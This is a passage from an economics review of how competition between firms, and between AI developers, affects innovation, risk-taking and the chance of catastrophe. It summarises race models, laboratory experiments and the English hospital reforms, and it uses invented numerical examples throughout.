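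Evidence from competition cases is mixed too. Innovation increased after the American telephone company AT&T was broken up, but a study of American price-fixing cartels found that their members innovated more while the cartels were operating, perhaps because they had more money for research. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U "has held up reasonably well" and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Their review isn't fully independent, since one of them helped write the 2005 study, but it does include the contrary results. The British evidence seems good enough to support a general tendency, but a curve fitted to British companies of the 1970s and 1980s isn't a sound basis for estimating the optimal level of competition for AI.

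### Testing the effect in a laboratory

Real firms don't end up level with or behind their rivals by chance, and whatever put them there may also affect how much they invest. Aghion and colleagues removed this problem by having people, mostly students in Zurich, play the role of firms in the model.

In the main experiment, 86 people played in pairs. A player whose turn it was to invest chose their chance of moving up one level, up to 80 percent. The cost rose steeply, from 96 points for a 40 percent chance to 384 for an 80 percent chance. After each round, a leader received 200 points and a laggard received none. Players on the same level received 100 points each in the version without competition and none under full competition. Laggards also had a free 30 percent chance of catching up, which represented copying.

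Everyone played both versions. In some sessions each game had a 10 percent chance of ending after every round, which gave players reason to think ahead, and in others the chance was 80 percent. A computer randomly chose who started level and who started behind. The analysis used only first-round choices, because later positions depended partly on earlier decisions.

Under full competition, players who started level invested 35 percent more in the long games and 28 percent more in the short ones, while laggards invested 20 percent less in the long games and 42 percent less in the short ones. All four changes were statistically significant. The difference between long and short games was significant only for laggards. The experiment therefore supports the idea that patience makes laggards less discouraged by competition, but it doesn't show whether patience also strengthens level players' wish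 to escape it.

A second experiment followed 118 people through games of 50 rounds and added an intermediate degree of competition. Pairs spent less time tied as competition got tougher, as the model predicts. The leading player's average final level was 11.7 without competition, 12.2 with intermediate competition and 13.5 with full competition. So the experiments reproduced both effects on individual firms but not the downward half of the inverted U.

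Early in these longer games, laggards one step behind invested more when competition was tougher, but later the pattern reversed. The two equations can't produce the early result, because in them the prospect of a future lead reduces a laggard's discouragement but never outweighs it. That prospect may have mattered more in the longer games because they had no automatic catching up and no limit on the lead. But players had reached these positions through their own choices, so this is weaker evidence than the first-round results.

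AI developers don't seem to be easily discouraged either. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) uses data from LM Arena, a site that ranks language models by which answers people prefer. It finds that developers improve more in the categories where they are behind, and that the front of the field has become more crowded. The paper attributes this to diminishing returns, which let a laggard catch up faster than a leader can advance. Easy copying has a similar effect in the step-by-step model. Because the study measured the models' performance, it doesn't show whether laggards spent more or just got more for their money. Like all the evidence so far, it also concerns capability rather than safety.

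### When the extra investment makes products safer

The step-by-step model does not represent harm. Fudenberg and Koh similarly note that in the classic models of research races, research creates no shared risk of disaster. The British data count a patent on a better brake the same as one on a faster engine if later patents cite them equally often. The players in the laboratory had no precautions to take and could not hurt anyone outside the game.

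The logic can still apply to safety if a step forward means a safer product. Suppose buyers recognise the improvement and pay for it, as some car buyers do. If the safer of two firms earns 0.2 and level firms earn nothing, each level firm chooses a research intensity of 0.40, as before, but the research now goes into safety. If buyers notice so little of the improvement that it adds only 0.05 to profit, the intensity falls to 0.14. If they notice nothing, innovating adds nothing to profit, and the firm does no safety research however fierce the competition is.

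English hospitals come close to a test of this, because the government changed what they competed on. In the 1990s they competed for contracts mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that more competition in those years was associated with more deaths from heart attacks, but also with shorter waiting times. Buyers could easily see waiting times, and the researchers concluded that hospitals facing competition had cut back on the quality that buyers couldn't observe.

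Under rules the government introduced in 2006, family doctors had to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, hospitals received a fixed price for each treatment, and patients could get information about quality. Because the price was fixed, a hospital could no longer attract patients by being cheaper. If the fixed price is higher than the cost of treating one more patient, each extra patient is profitable, and hospitals should keep improving quality to attract more of them until the profit is gone.

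*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Heart-attack death rates had been higher where hospitals faced more competition, but after the reform they were lower there, and treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart-attack mortality, which averaged 13.8 percent, fell faster in more competitive areas. In areas one standard deviation higher on the paper's measure of competition, it fell by about 0.31 percentage points more each year.

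Patients could choose where to have planned treatment, but people having a heart attack don't compare hospitals, so the mechanism was less direct than buyers choosing the safest product. Cooper and colleagues argue that competition for planned treatment led hospitals to improve their management, and that this helped emergency patients too. They also point out that family doctors can judge quality much better than a patient who has one operation, because they send many patients to the same hospitals and see how they fare. Companies that buy AI systems might rely on expert evaluators in the same way.

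The same reform had the opposite effect on some treatments, probably because competition improved care only where better care was profitable. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. The fixed price likely didn't cover the cost of these operations, so hospitals had no financial reason to attract more patients by doing them well.

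Even when safety does earn a reward, a race for capability can crowd it out. Suppose a developer puts effort *z* into capability and *s* into safety, and its payoff is

*a* · *z* + *b* · *s* − *z*²/2 − *s*²/2 − *k* · *z* · *s*.

Here *a* and *b* are the rewards for capability and safety. If *k* is positive, each kind of work hinders the other, for instance because both need the same engineers. If *k* is negative, each makes the other more valuable, as with self-driving cars. Suppose a rival catches up, so that the reward for capability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 while the reward for safety stays at 0.2.

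| How the two kinds of work interact | Safety effort before | Safety effort after |
|---|---|---|
| They get in each other's way (*k* = 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Each makes the other more valuable (*k* = −0.5) | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The numbers are invented. Capability effort rises in every row, but safety effort roughly halves in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

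An AI developer may face more than one of these cases at once. A company that buys an AI agent to write software will pay for one that is less likely to delete its files, because the company would bear the damage. Close rivals therefore have a reason to compete on that kind of safety, much as English hospitals competed for patients after 2006. The same company gains little from an agent that is less likely to help a stranger design a weapon. Unless someone else rewards the developer for preventing that harm, closer competition raises the return on capability but not the return on this kind of safety.

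## How the size of the gap changes who gambles

In the race models so far, a developer that cuts corners gets further in the same time. Cutting corners can also make its progress less predictable. A developer might train its largest model on an untried design without running small trials first, which could put it well ahead or waste six months.

An invented example shows who gains from each kind of risk. A laggard trails by *d*, and luck then widens or narrows the gap. Luck follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so when *d* is 1, the gap is as large as a typical swing. The laggard can either cut corners to gain 0.5 in speed or take a gamble that raises the standard deviation to 2 without changing its average progress.

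| Gap (*d*) | Chance of winning without cutting corners | Gain from more speed | Gain from a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19 points | 0 points |
| 1 | 16% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 2 | 2% | 4 points | 14 points |
| 4 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.1 points | 2 points |

Laggards are tempted to gamble when they are still within reach of the leader. At a gap of 2, extra speed rarely closes the distance, but the gamble raises the laggard's chance of winning from 2 to 16 percent. At a gap of 4, neither helps much. Level rivals are tempted by speed instead, because they gain a lot from it, while the gamble is as likely to hurt them as to help. A leader should avoid the gamble, which cuts its chance of winning from 84 to 69 percent if it is ahead by 1.

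### Gambling to catch up

A losing sports team has little to lose from a desperate move. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which research competition is similar, with the leader choosing a safe technology and the laggard a risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for Broke or Play It Safe?*, studied two players whose choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average direction. They found that patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

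*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) adds the laggard's option to quit to the theory. In its model, two competitors pay a running cost to stay in a contest, and at any moment only the current leader can win. Each can make steady progress or gamble. The laggard always gambles while it stays in, even if gambling slows it down on average, because steady progress would never close the gap. It drops out once it is too far behind.

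Liu's equations imply that a bigger prize keeps a laggard gambling when it is further behind. Suppose the leader takes two and a half years on average to win, and both developers discount the future at 10 percent a year. Suppose also that the gamble is as fast on average as steady work but typically moves the laggard six months forward or back over a year. If the leader's expected winnings are four times its running costs, the laggard quits when it is about nine months behind. If they are ten times its running costs, the laggard quits when it is about 14 months behind.

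The leader sometimes gambles too. If the risky method is somewhat faster on average than steady work, the leader adopts it when the laggard is close to quitting, because one lucky advance would end the contest. If the method is much faster, both competitors use it throughout.

*Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews, 2016) gives another reason for laggards to switch methods. In its model, ordinary research gets more expensive for a firm the further it falls behind, while a long-shot method costs the same at any distance. When the gap is large enough, the laggard switches to the long shot.

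In all of these models, the gamble puts only the gambler's own progress at risk. A laggard that bets on an unusual research idea may lose a year's work without making anyone less safe. The theory gives reason to worry about safety only when the gamble also endangers others, as it would if the laggard released a powerful system it had barely tested.

### Laggards that give up

An older line of theory predicts that laggards do less of everything. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can end a race if the leader can always stay in front and the prize is too small to pay for two research programmes. The laggard foresees that it would eventually give up, so it gives up now. It stays in only if it has some hope of overtaking, for instance because the leader learns what the laggard is doing only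 after a delay.

In one version of their model, a firm can take one step towards a patent in each period or pay more than twice as much to take two. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 15. If two firms are tied with six or fewer steps to go, both take two steps per period, and together they spend 30 each period. If one firm is two steps ahead, the other quits, and the leader slows to one step per period, spending 5.

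When the gap is one step, neither firm can be sure what the other will do. If the leader has one step left, the laggard quits 80 percent of the time and otherwise sprints, hoping that the leader is moving at its slower pace. The leader guards against this by sprinting 70 percent of the time.

The change is less abrupt in later models. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the laggard and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. If the same holds for AI, a wide gap would be safer in one respect, because a developer that has stopped trying to catch up has no reason to cut corners. These results are less informative about a laggard that is still trying. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a 1987 model of a two-stage race, the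 laggard invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose a risky path.

*An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) studied the computer disk drive industry, which was well suited to spotting races between firms. It found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, contrary to the idea that firms get discouraged when they fall behind. This fits a theory by Jennifer Reinganum in which an established leader, like Arrow's monopolist, has less to gain from innovating.

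The pattern could also have arisen because a backward product is easier to improve or because the weakest laggards had left the industry, so Lerner added controls for technological opportunity, limits on firms' access to finance, and firm turnover. The pattern was weaker where firms made drives for their own use or where there were many entrants. These firms probably had less reason to react to a particular rival, which supports the view that the race itself caused the result.

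Lerner's finding is consistent with the laboratory experiment in which tougher competition discouraged laggards, because a laggard can invest less than it would under weaker competition and still invest more than the leader. But like the British patent data, Lerner's data measure innovation, not safety.

### When a laggard risks a shared disaster

Stafford and colleagues model a race in which each side can wait or gamble, and a failed gamble can hurt everyone. Two states start with some knowledge of a technology, on a scale from 1 to 3, and in each period either may advance a level by chance. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, at a higher risk of disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can win without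 danger.

The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity is below 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster. A laggard at level 1 can deploy only one version, which is dangerous. If the laggard reaches level 2, it can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk.

Suppose the laggard's version has a 20 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster each time it is used. At level 2, a state could instead use a version with a 29 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster, or a stronger one with a 40 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of disaster. If research is slow, these invented numbers give the following chances that the race ends in disaster:

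| Enmity | Laggard one level behind | Laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 3% |

A laggard that waits will almost certainly lose. Deploying has a 30 percent chance of ending the race one way or the other, which would spare the laggard a defeat whose harm equals the level of enmity, *e*, but it also has a 10 percent chance of disaster. The gamble is worthwhile when 0.3 · *e* is greater than 0.1, so enmity must be above roughly one third. At an enmity of 0.4, the laggard gambles. The leader then switches to its own most powerful version, because it would rather risk a disaster than give the laggard more chances to cause one. If the laggard catches up, both states use the safer version and the risk falls sharply.

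At lower enmity, catching up tends to raise the risk, because a laggard that had been waiting now has something safe enough to deploy. With slow research, the increase is too small to show in the table. If enmity is very low, both states wait for level 3 and the risk is zero. A laggard whose technology hardly works also waits, however hostile it is.

This differs from the 2013 model, where safety equals lead divided by enmity, so tied rivals drop every precaution. Here a tied rival can wait and learn, with a good chance of winning safely, so it has more to lose from a reckless attempt. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a developer that delays a release expects to learn something useful before its rival moves.

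Stafford and colleagues also found the pattern with more than two states, and when a disaster harms mainly the state that causes it. With three states, the safest race can be one with two states tied for the lead and one laggard. But where several outcomes were possible, they studied the least risky one, so real rivals could take more risk. The model suggests that outsiders could make some races safer by helping a laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues warn against relying on either approach, since reducing enmity may work better and never increases the risk in their model.

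### How a safer technology can raise the risk

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is called risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, where people take more risk because someone else will bear the harm. Modeling Cooperation's model already showed that competition can cancel the benefit of a safety breakthrough. In Stafford and colleagues' model, such a breakthrough can leave everyone in more danger.

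In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, one state is a level behind the other, and the weaker version of the technology has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the most powerful version has a risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while the gap lasts, and both use only the weaker version if the trailing state catches up. If that risk is below about 17 percent, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

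Now suppose researchers cut the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 percent. With the other numbers in the example, the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Even if they cut that version's risk to 5 percent, the lowest value the example allows, the chance of disaster would be about 5 percent, still slightly higher than the original 4 percent.

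Safety research backfires here because it makes a dangerous option just attractive enough to use. It is more likely to help when rivals are very hostile to each other, since they may already be using their most powerful technology and so can't switch to it in response. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes wait to share partial results until the technology is much safer, or try to make a less powerful version safe enough to be used instead.

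That advice depends on knowing how close a developer is to changing its mind, and outsiders rarely know this. The sudden jump also comes from developers having only a few versions to choose from. If they could adjust their risk gradually, they might offset only part of a safety improvement. Making a system safer should most clearly reduce the danger when the company has already decided to release it.

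### What a leader does with its lead

A developer with a lead has room to be careful, but may use it for something else. In the 1983 patent race model, a leader whose lead was secure slowed down to save money. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as it would with no rival. This is only partly reassuring for AI, because a developer without rivals may still ignore harm to people outside the company.

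A comfortable lead can nevertheless reduce the reward for advancing further. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race where danger depends only on the more advanced technology, so the laggard adds none until it overtakes. In the main example, profit is proportional to market share. A leader with 90 percent of the market could therefore raise its profit by at most a ninth, while a firm with half the market could double it. As a result, the leader stops at a lower level of danger, provided its rival doesn't threaten to pass it.

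The leader may even do better by giving up its lead. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader whose technology is exactly as advanced as safety research can handle. It can slow to the pace of safety research, which lets its rival catch up, or race ahead into danger. Its choice depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up. In one of their examples, with the value of racing set at 100, slowing down is worth about 107 to the leader if the rival will then slow down too, but only 98.5 if the rival will keep racing.

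When the danger is high enough, the leader gains from slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. But if its technology is already far beyond what safety research can handle, the leader keeps racing, because a pause would take a long time and the existing system would stay dangerous throughout. So a leader doesn't always need to keep its lead to stay safe, but it has more reason to slow down before the danger has built up than after.

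A leader could also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the most dangerous part of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leader shares some tested discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular technology. Cash works less well because a laggard that has received a single payment can go back to racing, and a leader making regular payments can stop once it is too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

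The size of the gap determines whether such a deal is possible. When both the prize and the benefits of earlier advances are large, the gap must be neither too wide nor too narrow. A distant laggard can't pressure the leader enough to make it share. Stafford and Trager compare the bargain to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though protection by nuclear-armed allies also helps explain why the others held back.

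## Companies that share the risk of a disaster

When one company's mistake could ruin every company, rivals share an interest in avoiding such a mistake, but each still gains by being ahead. Recent economic models cover how companies in this position decide when to release a system, how to divide resources between speed and safety, and when to stop developing more dangerous technology. Most of these models assume identical firms, so they apply more to level rivals than to a leader and a company behind it.

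### Releasing now or letting a rival go first

In the release model of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases its product learns within one period whether it is safe, and can then withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that waits can run tests. A safe product always passes these tests, but an unsafe one may pass too. The firm can also watch what happens to a rival that releases first, and it learns a lot from this if the two products are likely to have the same faults. Shared faults are plausible in AI because many systems build on a few underlying models.

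Waiting also gives up the first-mover advantage, the larger share of the market that an early firm keeps.

The model can produce opposite failures. Suppose a sole seller of a safe product earns 1 per period and a sole seller of an unsafe one loses 1. Also suppose that an early firm keeps 75 percent of the market and that the two products have exactly the same faults. In one case, the products have a 55 percent chance of being unsafe and tests catch every fault. In the other, the chance is 65 percent and tests catch 70 percent of faults.

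| What a firm earns on average | 55% unsafe, perfect tests | 65% unsafe, weaker tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both release now | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Both wait and test | 0.225 | 0.009 |
| It releases and its rival waits | 0.238 | −0.038 |
| It waits and its rival releases | 0.113 | 0.088 |

With perfect tests, each firm earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both release and earn 0.175, though both would have earned 0.225 by waiting. With weaker tests and a higher risk, each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. Each would like the other to release first and show whether the technology is safe, but both wait, though both would have earned more by releasing together.

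With this first-mover advantage, and with the two periods weighted equally, the outcome depends on the chance that a product is unsafe. If that chance is below 50 percent, both firms release at once. Between 50 and 60 percent, a race to the bottom can occur, depending on how good the tests are and how similar the products are. Between 60 and about 73 percent, the usual failure is too little early release. Above 73 percent, nobody releases in the first period. If an early firm keeps only 60 percent of the market, a race to the bottom can occur only between 50 and 55 percent.

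These outcomes are failures by the model's standard, which is the firms' combined profit, but they may not be failures for outsiders. If a disaster would do society enough harm, it is best for nobody to release early, so outsiders benefit when firms wait for each other. Below 50 percent, the firms release early because they pay for too little of the harm, not because they compete, since they would do the same if they coordinated.

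Choi and colleagues calculate how much liability would fix that. If consumers gain as much from a safe product as its maker does, a firm should pay for half of the harm an unsafe one causes, because it receives only half of the benefit of a safe one. Liability set this way makes the firms' joint interest match society's, but each firm may still release early to get ahead of the other.

Firms are more likely to rush to release when their products are similar. If two products share the same faults and one is safe, the other almost certainly is too, so a head start is more valuable. In the example with perfect tests, firms whose products had unrelated faults would be willing to wait as long as each expected the other to wait. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest policies that encourage more varied technology, such as giving academic researchers access to computing power. They also suggest supporting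 AI models that anyone can download, which would weaken the first-mover advantage.

Tan (2025) emphasizes liability more in *The Suicide Region*, arguing that the race to AGI can stop only if developers bear the cost of ruin. But courts can't collect enough to cover the worst disasters.

### When more money makes AI safer

Choi and colleagues study only when firms release, and leave out how much they invest in safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. They find that below a critical number of firms, a firm can expect to benefit if someone builds AGI, and giving every firm more resources makes a disaster less likely. Above that number, firms expect AGI to do them more harm than good but race anyway, and more resources make a disaster more likely.

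A simple example with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm gains 1 if it is the first to build AGI and does so safely, gains nothing if a rival does, and loses 1 in a disaster, whoever causes it. A firm that puts more of its resources into speed is likely to finish sooner, but its AGI is more dangerous. The chance of disaster equals the share of resources it puts into speed, so a 20 percent share means a 20 percent chance. Firms also value a payoff less the longer they have to wait for it.

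| Number of firms | Chance that AGI causes a disaster | Chance with ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 27% | 29% |

More resources bring the end of the race closer, so firms care more about how it will end. With two firms, it will probably end well for them. Each can expect to gain even if it doesn't win right away, so it has less reason to rush. With six firms, each is more likely to suffer a disaster than to win safely. The disaster is now closer, and a firm can gain only by finishing first, so each puts more into speed. The critical number of firms in this example is three only because of the invented payoffs.

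If the result holds for real companies, limiting their computing power could backfire when there are only a few of them. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A public project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful.

The model could also explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A firm may want rules that bind everyone because they would let it spend more on safety without falling behind. It need not be unusually public-spirited to want such rules, though the model doesn't show that any particular executive is sincere.

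Because the firms are equally well resourced, the result is about the number of firms in the race, not how close they are. The two-firm race is the safest in the table, even though the two firms are exactly level.

### Why rivals end up equally careful

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason why a company that hopes to stay more careful than its competitors might not. In the paper's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI, for example by limiting what the AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and more likely to win customers, but if any developer's AI crosses an unknown danger point, everyone suffers a disaster.

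The chance of disaster therefore depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. Any other developer could loosen its own restrictions to the same level and make its AI stronger without adding to the risk, so all developers end up with the same restrictions, even if some care much more about winning than others. The developer that most wants to win determines how loose those restrictions are, because it is the most tempted to loosen them further.

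That the developers are level is therefore a result of this model, not an assumption. It also means that replacing one reckless developer with a careful one changes nothing if another equally reckless developer remains. The model also always has a very bad equilibrium, in which every developer drops all restrictions because the others have.

In Polborn's main example, risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. The chance of disaster in the best equilibrium is then

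1 / (1 + *N*² · (1 + π/*N*) / ((*N* − 1) · α · π)),

where *N* is the number of developers, π is the value of winning compared with the cost of a disaster, and α is decisiveness. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer ten times what winning is worth, so π is 0.1. If α is 3, the chance of disaster with two developers is 7 percent. If α is 30, so that an AI 1 percent stronger than its only rival wins 57 percent of the time, the chance is 42 percent. A developer with no rivals would take no risk at all, since it would win anyway.

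The chance of disaster is highest with two developers. With more developers, slightly looser restrictions are less likely to decide who wins, but a disaster is just as bad for the developer that causes it. For ten developers and an α of 30, the formula gives a 21 percent chance of disaster.

That figure is too low, because the formula only rules out gains from loosening restrictions slightly. At a 21 percent risk, one of the ten developers could loosen its restrictions by 10 percent and raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent, while adding about 2 percentage points to the risk. The lowest risk at which nobody gains from a larger change like this is about 34 percent. Ten developers are still safer than two, but by much less than the formula suggests.

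This seems to contradict the finding, in another paper Polborn co-wrote, that more firms make the race to AGI riskier. The models differ in where the danger comes from. In the AGI race, a firm's caution matters only if it finishes first, which is less likely when it has more rivals. In Polborn's earlier model, everyone's AI is in use, and a developer that loosens its restrictions beyond the rest creates all of the added risk, however many rivals it has. More developers are therefore less worrying if the danger comes from the single riskiest system than if each developer adds its own.

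### Deciding when to stop

Developers could also avoid a disaster by agreeing not to advance their technology any further. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask how far two identical firms would advance their technology before both stopped for good. A firm that stops keeps earning money from technology it has already built, but its rival may take some of its customers. The danger comes from further development and lasts until both firms have stopped.

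A firm gains from continuing as long as this increases its profit at a faster rate than it adds to the risk of losing everything. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, this condition sets a lower and an upper limit on how far they go. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed that a rival level with it would go no further. This belief makes continuing look as attractive as possible, because the firm expects to gain customers without its rival responding.

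The firms don't pass the upper limit because either one can end the race there. If one stops, its rival sees this and has no reason to continue alone.

Competition can raise the upper limit a lot for firms that are level with each other, but it doesn't remove the limit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where a period is taken to be a year, firms stop after about one year when better technology doesn't win customers from a rival. With a moderate reward for being ahead, they stop after 1.9 to 3.5 years. At 3.5 years, the danger is more than two and a half times as high as it was after one.

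This limit can fail if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then loses customers while the danger continues, so each would prefer the other to stop first. If they take long enough to notice, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

The more dangerous racing is, the longer firms can take to notice that a rival has stopped without making endless racing possible. This is because greater danger makes firms more willing to stop first. In another example, a year of development raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 25 percent. If a year of racing carries an extreme 63 percent chance of disaster, endless racing is possible only if firms take more than 15 years on average to notice that a rival has stopped. If the chance is 45 percent, the limit is 7 years.

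Distrust is a harder problem. If each firm thinks its rival may never stop racing, whatever happens, faster detection can both help and hurt. It helps a firm that stops first, because a willing rival will soon follow. But it also means a firm loses less by racing on until it has proof that its rival has stopped, and neither firm will get that proof if both wait for it.

In the same example, with the higher level of danger, suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The formulas then give the following results for two firms that are in fact both willing:

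| Average time to notice that a rival has stopped | What the two firms do |
|---|---|
| Three years | Either stop together immediately or race until disaster |
| One year | Race until disaster |
| Three months | Stop with a probability of at least 40% |

For firms that barely trust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none, because cutting detection time from three years to one removes the only good outcome. When detection takes three years, waiting for proof that a rival has stopped is so risky that a firm might as well stop on the expected date. At one year, waiting is worth the risk, but detection is still too slow for any firm to want to stop first. At three months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

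This result depends on the assumption that firms can't restart once they stop. Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and restart in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They find that evenly matched firms pause if their technology is only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle and race if it is far ahead, as a firm in the lead does.

### How much faster a race might be

Gan gives the most detailed estimate of how much rivalry speeds up AI development. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three identical labs choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research, while 5 percent always goes to safety. Racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule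 sets the same capability research share for every lab, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

In the model, the gains to labs from a month of delay are weighed against the losses. Danger is the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe. Under a common rule, labs wait another month if doing so lowers this total by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points: 0.75 because it counts only a third of the danger it adds, and another 7.5 because a month's delay makes it less likely to win the commercial prize.

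Much of this comes from Gan's assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the reward for speed that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for speed would have to be for labs to race this fast, and what might happen if a rule removed that reward, but it doesn't show that labs would race this fast.

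The benefit of the common rule is smaller if AI is less dangerous to begin with. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to about 4 percent. No reward for speed could make labs in the model choose to spend half of their compute on research if racing carries less than about a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, or if the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months.

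The rule also nearly halts capability research, cutting it from 50 percent of compute to 0.06 percent. If the labs could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 47 percent. The benefit of delay depends entirely on safety research making steady progress in the meantime. Without that progress, the labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

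If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what a common rule achieves. The rivals' response partly supports the claim by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors that a firm can slow its rivals by credibly committing to be careful. But in Gan's model, rivals may respond to a small cut by speeding up if the prize for winning is small compared with what every surviving lab keeps.

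Gan finds that open publication could do as much as a common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead. Each lab would also have to count all of the danger its research added, because that research would make every other lab's AI more advanced. In practice, publication would do less, because labs publish late and keep some findings private. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could use whatever the labs published.

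The White House accord doesn't slow the labs in Gan's model, because it leaves them free to choose their speed. If it led every lab to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would offset some of the benefit by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would fall to 4 percent. Gan has no evidence that the accord will increase safety work by this much, so 54 percent is not a forecast.

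### What a lead would change

In all of these models, evenly matched rivals take more risk when a small advantage brings a larger reward. In Choi and colleagues' model, that reward is a larger market share for the first firm to release. In Polborn's, it is a better chance of winning with a slightly stronger AI. In Gan's, halving the reward for arriving early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent, even though the labs remain equally close. A government could therefore try to reduce the danger between evenly matched rivals by making the lead less valuable, without changing who has it.

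The models show much less about what would happen if one developer pulled ahead. Gan's labs, for instance, all start level, and the paper lists observable leads among its omissions. But its formulas can give a rough idea if we assume that one of the three labs has a fixed head start over the other two and nothing else changes. The table shows how much danger another month of delay would have to remove before a lab accepted it.

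| Head start | Leader | Each laggard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 points | 8.3 points |
| One year | 7.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Two years | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |

A lead makes every lab more willing to slow down, especially the leader. An extra month helps each lab less, since the leader is already likely to win and the laggards are unlikely to catch up. But a one-year lead changes little, because in Gan's model it gives the leader only a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. Even with a two-year lead, the leader would delay a month only if that improved safety about 18 times as much as a common rule would require. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a laggard tries a riskier method, which could make a wide gap more dangerous than the calculation implies.

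## Contests between people: experiments and sport

In the models of racing firms, each firm works out its best choice and makes it. People in real contests may be less calculating, so evidence from contests where researchers can measure risk-taking is useful. Experiments can imitate an AI race closely, but usually for small sums of money. Sport and finance offer much larger rewards, but their risks are less like those of AI.

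### An AI race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

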